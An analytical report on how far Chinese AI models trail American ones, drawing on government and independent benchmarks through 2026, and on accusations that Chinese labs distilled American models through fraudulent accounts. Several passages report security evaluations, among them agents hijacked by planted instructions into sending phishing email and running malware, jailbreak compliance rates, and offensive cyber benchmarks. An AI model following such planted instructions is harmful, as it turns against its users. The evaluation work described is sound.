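In September 2025 the US government began publishing its own measurements of whether Chinese models were worse than American ones. China has much less computing power, which should eventually make its models worse. By July 2026, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Other analysts' estimates of the gap ranged from zero to one year. Much of the disagreement arose because they were measuring different things.

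### DeepSeek and Kimi K2

For its first evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's strongest, on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks, according to NIST.

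In November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. CAISI published its scores beside the earlier ones:

| Test (% solved) | R1 | V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | gpt-oss | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
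| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 85.5 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 72.6 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 71.2 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| School competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 75.0 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 91.8 |

These models are within five points of one another on general knowledge but up to 57 points apart on hacking. CAISI's main comparison slightly favored the American side because it compared V3.1 with whichever American model did best on each test. GPT-5 led V3.1 by 33 points on Cybench, but Opus 4 led by only seven, and V3.1 beat Opus 4 in mathematics. V3.1 also beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on six of the eight tests in CAISI's full table. Developers who wanted downloadable weights therefore had good reason to consider a Chinese model, even though the best closed American models were stronger.

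CAISI measured R1 at 25.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, while DeepSeek had reported 49.2%. On the science questions their results were only about a point apart. A science question needs just an answer, but in a software test the model runs commands, reads the results and tries again, inside a program that the tester supplies. The tester also limits how much text the model can process. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers' for such reasons. CAISI tested the American models under the same conditions, so the comparison between countries is more reliable than either score for R1 on its own.

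DeepSeek did worst on security. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they read, such as an email. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Despite DeepSeek's reputation for low cost, one American model performed about as well as V3.1 for 35% less on average.

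CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Most of the scores support that judgment, though the model scored 14 points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench, another cyber test. It also beat GPT-5 in mathematics, but by less than one problem on a 58-problem test. CAISI compared it with GPT-5 and Opus 4, which it described as older models, so the American lead that November was probably larger than the table shows.

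Kimi K2 Thinking was more censored in Chinese than in English. Its answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when testers asked in Chinese, and 7% when they asked in English. In its first month, developers downloaded the model a tenth as often as they had downloaded DeepSeek's R1.

### How nine tests became eight months

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. The scores below are from NIST, and the last column averages the gaps within each field:

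| Field | V4 Pro (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 32 | 71 | 39 |
| Abstract reasoning | 46 | 79 | 33 |
| Software engineering | 74, 44 | 81, 78 | 20.5 |
| Natural sciences | 74, 90 | 79, 96 | 5.5 |
| Mathematics | 97, 96, 96 | 100, 96, 99 | 2 |

CAISI can place a new model on its ability scale without running every test it used for older models, as long as the tests overlap enough. The full comparison drew on 16 benchmarks and 35 models. CAISI gives the five fields equal weight, however many benchmarks each contains. It then fits one trend line to the American models that set a new national record for ability and another to the Chinese models that did the same. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines, which was roughly eight months. V4 Pro's score of 800 was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

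The statistical error in this lag is small. If GPT-5 scored about 800, American models gained about 460 points in the eight months before GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error equals about two weeks.

The choice of tests matters much more. V4 Pro did worst in the two fields that had only one benchmark each, and those two benchmarks made up 40% of the weight. CAISI had also estimated V4 Pro's cyber score from a subset of the tasks. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of 20 points with fields weighted equally, 14 with benchmarks weighted equally, and only 3.4 on the five science and mathematics tests. Weighting fields equally is sensible because otherwise the field with the most benchmarks would dominate the result, but someone else could use the same scores to report that the gap had almost disappeared.

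V4 Pro was much further behind in ability than an eight-month lag might suggest. On a task that V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. Much of that lead was recent. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 999, and GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 1,260.

CAISI's finding on cost had also changed. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI compared the cost of running each model on tasks that both solved, which is fairer than comparing prices per token because some models use far more tokens than others. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* cites a study in which a DeepSeek model used 23 times as many tokens as its OpenAI rival to get about the same result.

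### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and claimed that the model's coding ability fell between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, but rejected the comparison with Opus. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, below the 60% scored by the older Opus 4.6.

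CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cyber it was similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months old. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, also places the model in the same range as GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 but finds it less reliable. In one suite of long, multi-stage attacks, GLM-5.2 often completed the first stages but solved none of the challenges.

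CAISI's change of tests probably explains a good part of the drop in the lag from eight months to six. The benchmarks behind GLM-5.2's overall score no longer included abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had been 33 points behind. GLM-5.2 was released two months after V4 Pro, yet the two Chinese models' scores were never more than about two points apart on the seven software, science and mathematics tests given to both. GLM-5.2 was better at cyber tasks, which may account for some of the improvement.

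CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 also showed that Chinese models don't have to be insecure. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused to develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws) when the testers didn't state a bad purpose. Anyone who downloads the weights can also remove the refusals.

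### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September newer American models had pushed it down to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

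CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published a joint test of Kimi K3's cyber skills a week after the model's release. One part used ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The tester gives a model a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

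The other part was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms, so the result shows that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly protected company once someone has given it a way in. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) warns that the model's overall cyber rating relies on ExploitBench alone.

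The governments switched off some of the American models' safeguards so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. This is the right way to compare capabilities, but it makes the American models look more dangerous than the versions most customers can use. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so a criminal might get more help from it than from those versions of the American models, even though it is weaker.

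Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and published its own cyber scores. It claimed the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it ranked GLM-5.3 behind only those two among the models it tested, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If these scores are right, Z.ai's models had improved a lot in two months. But companies choose which results to publish, and Z.ai may have tested the American models with their safeguards on, in which case some of those models' failures could be refusals.

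Z.ai treated the model as dangerous. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company at first gave access only to selected security partners and withheld the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation.

### The British measurement

UK AISI also measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, using only cyber tasks. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. In "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

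This is the best evidence that the gap narrowed, because UK AISI kept the same 70 short tasks to allow comparison with earlier models. But the 2026 figure comes from two models, and only eight of the tasks were at expert level. UK AISI also cautioned that its result did not show whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

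Kimi K3 had not matched these jumps by July. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, below the 40.7% that CAISI had recorded for GPT-5.5 and well below Mythos Preview's 57.2%. The two evaluations aren't perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored three points higher in the second, but the difference is too small to change the order. After jumps like these, the lag starts small and grows by a month every month until another developer catches up.

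### Objections to the government's tests

Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) points out that CAISI's first evaluation left out DeepSeek's V3.2, which had appeared that same week. CAISI could hardly have tested it in time. A fairer criticism is that the evaluation covered only DeepSeek, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew a conclusion about "American AI" in general. CAISI largely answered this by later testing models from Moonshot and Z.ai.

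Outsiders also can't inspect two of the tests in the V4 Pro evaluation, PortBench and the abstract reasoning test, which belongs to the independent ARC Prize Foundation. Without them, the average gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 would fall from 20 points to about 13. CAISI has good reason to keep some questions secret, because developers could train on them if they were published. It says it chose its benchmarks in advance instead of picking those on which V4 Pro did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on a public science test to check that it was running the model properly. Those steps make deliberate manipulation unlikely, but outsiders still have to trust CAISI that PortBench is a good test.

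Testers may also fail to get the best performance out of an unfamiliar model. UK AISI thinks its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune the tests to suit them. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai had written and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without that prompt, a difference larger than some estimates of the gap between the two countries.

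The security comparison has a different fairness problem. CAISI tested the closed American models as products, with their companies' filters running, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra protection. Someone who downloads the model would use it that way, but a customer of Z.ai's service might get different results.

Lutnick described the first evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) treated "adversary AI" as the government's description of Chinese models in general. The White House's instructions to CAISI also refer to "adversary" systems, so Lutnick did not invent the idea. His language is a reason to look harder at what CAISI chose to emphasise. For instance, the announcement listed adoption among DeepSeek's weaknesses, although downloads of its models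 had risen nearly 1,000% since January.

The scores don't depend on Commerce Secretary Lutnick's wording, and CAISI later published results that suited him much less. It found that V4 Pro was cheaper than its nearest American competitor on most tests, and it thought a Chinese company had probably made the world's best open-weight model. CAISI would have been unlikely to publish either finding if it were adjusting its results to please him.

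### Three per cent behind

On 5 October 2026 Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, wrote that the best Chinese models were 3% behind their American rivals. The gap had been 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the scores behind the 3% figure. On LiveBench, a collection of questions, puzzles and tasks, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Four days later *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, called the 3% gap the "lowest on record".

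The figure is the difference in scores divided by the American score:

$$\frac{83.4 - 81.1}{83.4} \approx 2.8\%$$

The same two scores also show how many marks each model lost:

$$\frac{100 - 81.1}{100 - 83.4} = \frac{18.9}{16.6} \approx 1.14$$

DeepSeek's model therefore gained 3% fewer marks but lost about 14% more. The second figure is often more useful to a company that has to find and fix a model's mistakes. The two figures diverge further as scores approach 100. On CAISI's graduate-level science test, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, so V4 Pro gave two and a half times as many wrong answers.

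Neither calculation gives a lag in months, because neither uses the date when an American model first scored 81.1. LiveBench also separates the leading models poorly. V4.1 Flash came sixth but scored only 2.3 points below the top model. Lea himself cautioned that rankings shift, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which called the gap "effectively closed", has the same limitation, as Tech Jack Solutions (2026) notes.

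Artificial Analysis uses harder tests and found a much wider gap. At the end of November, its best American score was 65 and its best Chinese score was 47, a gap of 28% by Bloomberg's method, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In June, on an earlier version of the index, Fable 5 scored 60 and GLM-5.2 scored 51, a gap of 15%. The American lead may well have grown between June and November, but Artificial Analysis changed its method during that time, so the two gaps can't be used to measure by how much.

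*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 was nine points behind Fable 5 in June but equalled GPT-5.4, a model only 3.4 months older.

### Tests that developers have seen

Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, compared public benchmarks with private ones. Before GLM-5.2 came out, he found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. His results support CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag without depending on any government test. They also help explain why V4 Pro seemed only two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. Ihle thinks Chinese laboratories may be tuning their models to public benchmarks, possibly without meaning to.

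GLM-5.2 fitted the pattern at first. It was about seven months behind on WeirdML, a private set of unusual machine-learning problems that Ihle runs, and a year behind on SimpleBench, which uses trick questions to test common sense. The LessWrong post *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* similarly describes performance getting worse as benchmarks become harder to target, though "not excessively". Distillation could have the same effect if a model that copies a stronger model's answers learns to answer the usual kinds of question better than unusual ones.

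But GLM-5.2 then beat GPT-5.5 on a test of office work that Artificial Analysis published after GLM-5.2's release, according to Hindustan Times. Z.ai could not have trained on those questions. Familiarity with the tests therefore explains only part of the disagreement. Chinese models may also be worse at some of the skills that private tests emphasise, such as careful reasoning about an unfamiliar problem.

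### Chinese models and open models

The four-month lag that Epoch AI measured in early 2026 was for open-weight models. Epoch AI had earlier estimated this lag at three months. People often quote such figures as the gap between China and the United States because the best open models are mostly Chinese. The two gaps differ in principle, since American companies also publish open models and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

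If the leading open models in early 2026 were Chinese, China as a whole was at most about four months behind on Epoch AI's index, compared with an average of seven since 2023. But by late November Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, and Ahmed reported fears that the lag could reach nine months.

### Narrower for a while, and uneven throughout

The table lists the main claims and measurements made from January 2025 through November 2026. Some of the lags are the time between the release dates of models that the testers judged equal.

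| Date | Source | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Release dates of R1 and o1-preview | Reasoning models | About 4 months |
| April 2025 | AI executive quoted by the House Select Committee | American lead | "Closer to three months" than 18 (claim) |
| June 2025 | David Sacks, White House | AI in general | 3 to 6 months (claim) |
| September 2025 | NIST | DeepSeek V3.1, software and cyber | Best US model solved over 20% more tasks |
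| January to September 2025 | UK AISI | Open models, cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| April 2026 | Stanford AI Index | Benchmark scores | "Effectively closed" |
| May 2026 | NIST | V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open models, many tests | 4 months |
| By June 2026 | Ihle | Chinese models | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
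| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3, ExploitBench | 32.2% against 76.2% |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | LiveBench | 3% |
| November 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Combined index | 47 against 65 |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| November 2026 | Mozilla, cited by Ahmed | AI models | 3 to 6 months (claim) |

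The measured lags show no lasting trend. In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 nearly matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier; SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* scores V3 at 94.1 and GPT-4o at 95.5. Almost two years later, Epoch AI estimated about the same lag for GLM-5.3. The gap narrowed in the first half of 2026, at least for open models and cyber tasks, and probably widened again in the second half. Sacks's figure of three to six months was close to the shorter measurements but too low for broad tests with private questions.

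The gap changed differently in each field. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 14 points in September 2025 and by about one in July 2026. Part of that narrowing is a ceiling effect, since American models had reached 100%. In software repair, the gap shrank from 12 points to seven, then grew to 14 when CAISI added Mythos Preview. In hacking, CAISI found gaps of more than 30 points in both 2025 and 2026, and the gap reached 44 on exploit development.

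## 2025 to 2026: the charge that Chinese progress is copied from US models

Chinese laboratories have much less computing power than American ones, yet their best models have stayed about seven months behind on average. US officials increasingly attribute this to copying. In a November 2026 Reuters story, carried by The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, one official said Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

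Chinese companies have trained some models on the outputs of American models, and a few of their researchers have said so in print. It is much harder to show that this training accounts for most of China's progress.

### What a student model can learn

To distil a model, a developer trains the student to make the teacher's answers more likely. If *x* is the prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the training software adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

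$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each of the teacher's tokens. The student would learn more from the teacher's full list of probabilities for every token, but customers of closed models usually get only the text. They can choose what to ask, however, and CNAS (2026) points out that this lets a developer target particular skills.

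Stealing a model's weights differs from distillation because the thief gets the whole model and can run it without any training. Distillation requires a capable model to start from, chips to train it on and a great many well-chosen questions, and it only approximates the skills shown in the original model's answers. Distillation alone is also a poor way to overtake the original model.

Training on a stronger model's outputs can still help a lot. DeepSeek once trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In their R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning alone brought it to 47% on the AIME 2024 competition, while training it on R1's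 solutions brought it to 72.6%. These conditions were favourable because the Qwen model could learn from R1's complete reasoning, whereas American companies hide most of their models' reasoning.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged". A laboratory with no training programme of its own for a skill can gain enormously from a little data generated by another model, but most distillation is routine work such as cleaning up existing text. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that a stronger model's answers give a student model a good start in reasoning but are "far from being the primary driver of progress" in China.

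### OpenAI's accusation and DeepSeek's reply

In late January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but it didn't publish any. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers had noticed in 2024 that people allegedly linked to DeepSeek were taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. In April 2025 the House Select Committee judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had distilled American models unlawfully. The committee relied heavily on OpenAI, which told it that DeepSeek employees had got round safeguards to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models.

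DeepSeek gave its own account in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper with the reviewers' reports. Its researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They had trained the V3 base model on web pages and e-books, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but they said they had not deliberately added such answers in the last phase of that training.

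DeepSeek's denial is fairly convincing about R1's reasoning, since R1-Zero came close to o1 through reinforcement learning alone and other laboratories have used the published method successfully. It is less convincing about V3, because DeepSeek hasn't released the training data. Chinese models sometimes call themselves ChatGPT or Claude, but this doesn't prove copying, because a model could pick up the habit from chatbot conversations posted online.

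### Sixteen million exchanges

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, was far more detailed. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of holding over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets | Anthropic's grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, censorship-safe replies | Request data traced to specific researchers |
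| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, computer vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Request data, infrastructure and the timing of product plans |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the traffic harder to detect. The mixing also makes Anthropic's totals harder to check, and Anthropic didn't publish its logs. It said other companies had seen the same activity in some cases.

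When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, using a large set of coordinated fake accounts. Ordinary customers also move quickly to new models, but they don't usually use such accounts to do it.

DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Its total of 150,000 was less than a fifth of the number of examples it had used to retrain R1, which was 800,000. But some exchanges were unusually valuable because DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which partly gets around the original reasoning being hidden. Anthropic gave no dates for these requests, so we can't tell from them how DeepSeek made R1.

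Anthropic also claimed that Chinese advances "depend in significant part" on American capabilities, but it had counted requests and not measured how much they improved any model. The claim supported its case for export controls. Anthropic argued that people wrongly took Chinese progress as proof that the controls had failed, and that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips. An article in War on the Rocks argues nearly the opposite, that distillation saves so much computing power that export controls are no longer enough. Which of them is right depends on how much training a Chinese model still needs once its developer has the US model's answers.

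Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*, placed the accusation in a long debate about what separates fraud from standard industry practice. Few Chinese researchers see anything unethical in training on American models, since American laboratories trained theirs on text they took freely from the internet. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of copying, but it doesn't excuse the use of fake accounts.

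In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba was responsible for 151 million of them, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The number of messages was 11 times February's total, although Anthropic may also have become better at detecting such traffic. Anthropic then tightened its defences, at a possible cost of 5 to 7% of its revenue. Since it accepted that risk, it probably believes its own warning, even if the measures also hinder its competitors.

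### What Washington added

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, took up the charge in a memo. He wrote that the government "has information indicating" deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, mostly from China, as quoted by PC Gamer, which left readers to take the evidence on trust. He also wrote that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that only appear to match American ones, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China's embassy called the charge "pure slander".

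The State Department then told diplomats in a cable to raise the matter with other governments. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, TechRadar reported. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argued that the White House wanted to keep access to frontier AI, and competition over it, in line with American interests. That may well be the motive, but the distillation campaigns could still be real. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan would worry Chinese laboratories much.

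In July the White House said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken illicitly from American laboratories, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. The Chinese embassy called this "entirely unfounded". When Commerce Department officials complained at private meetings in Chengdu that month, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

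On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory naming Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies Anthropic had originally named. The six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies listed which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. This detail made the advisory much more useful than the April memo, but some of it may have come from the American companies, in which case it isn't independent confirmation.

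The agencies made two further claims with less support. They thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), though that would not mean it ordered them. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies also inferred from the scale of the requests that distillation was the core of the companies' work, not a supplement to it.

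Scale alone can't establish that. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion tokens taken from US models would be less than 0.1% of the total. But the last stages of training use far less data. If R1's 800,000 retraining examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would total four billion. Billions of tokens are therefore a tiny part of the data needed to build a base model, but plenty to teach it to reason or write software.

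The evidence that is easiest to check comes from Chinese researchers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other Chinese documents. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. In another, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. These papers show that training on US models' output is common, but they mostly concern small models and narrow tasks. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reviews dozens of papers and finds that the practice extends to military applications.

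Reuters also found Chinese government guidance that encourages distillation for industry, but none that tells companies to distil American models. Developers had recently asked China's industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of their output. They probably would not have needed to ask if the ministry had been running the campaigns.

### Does the steady lag prove copying?

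Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones since early 2025. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a regular cycle of distillation and release explains this better than independent invention does. But a follower who reads American papers, buys the same training data later or just learns that something is possible would also stay a few months behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release. The team had limited public information and no teacher model to copy.

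ByteDance offers better evidence that distillation matters. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not distil other companies' models and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese outlet LatePost, he said distillation could help ByteDance close the gap but would make it difficult "to truly surpass" the leaders. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* notes that The Information gave a more pragmatic explanation, that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. Either way, he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much the decision was setting ByteDance back.

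Chan told Congress that distillation "can only improve models to a limited extent" and pointed to original Chinese research that American scientists recognise. R1-Zero and V3's compressed memory are good examples of such research. Most of the serious disagreement is therefore about how much of China's progress comes from distillation.

### Thirteen months, less half

The Institute for Progress, the Washington think tank behind one of the estimates of rented chips, has tried to calculate how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories. According to ChinaTalk's description of the method, leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. The institute calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how abilities have grown with compute in the past. It then uses evidence such as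 DeepSeek's experiments with R1 to estimate that distillation cuts the lead by about half, to 6.5 months.

The first step implies a simple rule. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the compute ratio *R* is worth 3.25 months:

$$\text{lead in months} = 3.25 \times \log_2 R$$

This also means that 13 months of American progress is equivalent to a 16-fold increase in compute, or about 13-fold a year. If better methods account for a factor of four a year, as Amodei estimated, compute would have to grow a little over threefold a year to account for the rest, which is plausible.

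The result depends heavily on whose compute the analyst compares:

| Comparison | American advantage | Lead the rule predicts |
|---|---|---|
| All AI compute in each country | About 5 times | 7.5 months |
| Alibaba researcher's low figure | 10 times | 11 months |
| Institute for Progress | 16 times | 13 months |
| Largest training runs of 2025 | 33 times | 16 months |
| Alibaba researcher's high figure | 100 times | 22 months |

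The first row uses Epoch AI figures, cited in Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026), that give the United States nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute and China just over 14%. The Alibaba researcher is Lin Junyang, who put the American advantage at one to two orders of magnitude, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. The measured lag is seven months, which leaves almost nothing for distillation to explain in the first row and about 15 months in the last. Comparing laboratories makes more sense than comparing countries, because a laboratory can't train on its competitors' chips. The institute's ratio is therefore a better guide than the national one, although 16 is still not a precise figure.

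The second step is weaker. In DeepSeek's published experiments, the company owned the teacher model and used its complete reasoning to train fairly small student models. A Chinese laboratory copying Claude has a harder job, so an estimate based on those experiments could overstate what it gains. The estimate also makes little allowance for ideas that spread in other ways. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", which covers research papers, departing employees, stolen secrets and training data that becomes cheaper after a few months. In ChinaTalk's view, these add to the 6.5 months, but they could equally account for part of it.

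ChinaTalk also adds about two months to the American lead to account for models that companies use internally before release. If the true lead is nine months and the lead predicted from compute is 13, though, distillation and all other factors together reduce the lead by only four months. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that without distillation a gap of three to six months could almost double. That is in line with the institute's estimate as a proportion, but it is fewer months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* repeats the 16-fold ratio and the 6.5-month lag, so it shouldn't count as a further estimate.

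The institute wants the government to help companies fight distillation and to close gaps in the chip controls, and its estimate supports both. Anthropic goes further, arguing that stopping distillation and chip evasion could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. By the institute's rule, a 24-month lead would require a compute advantage of about 170 times, far more than most estimates of the current advantage.

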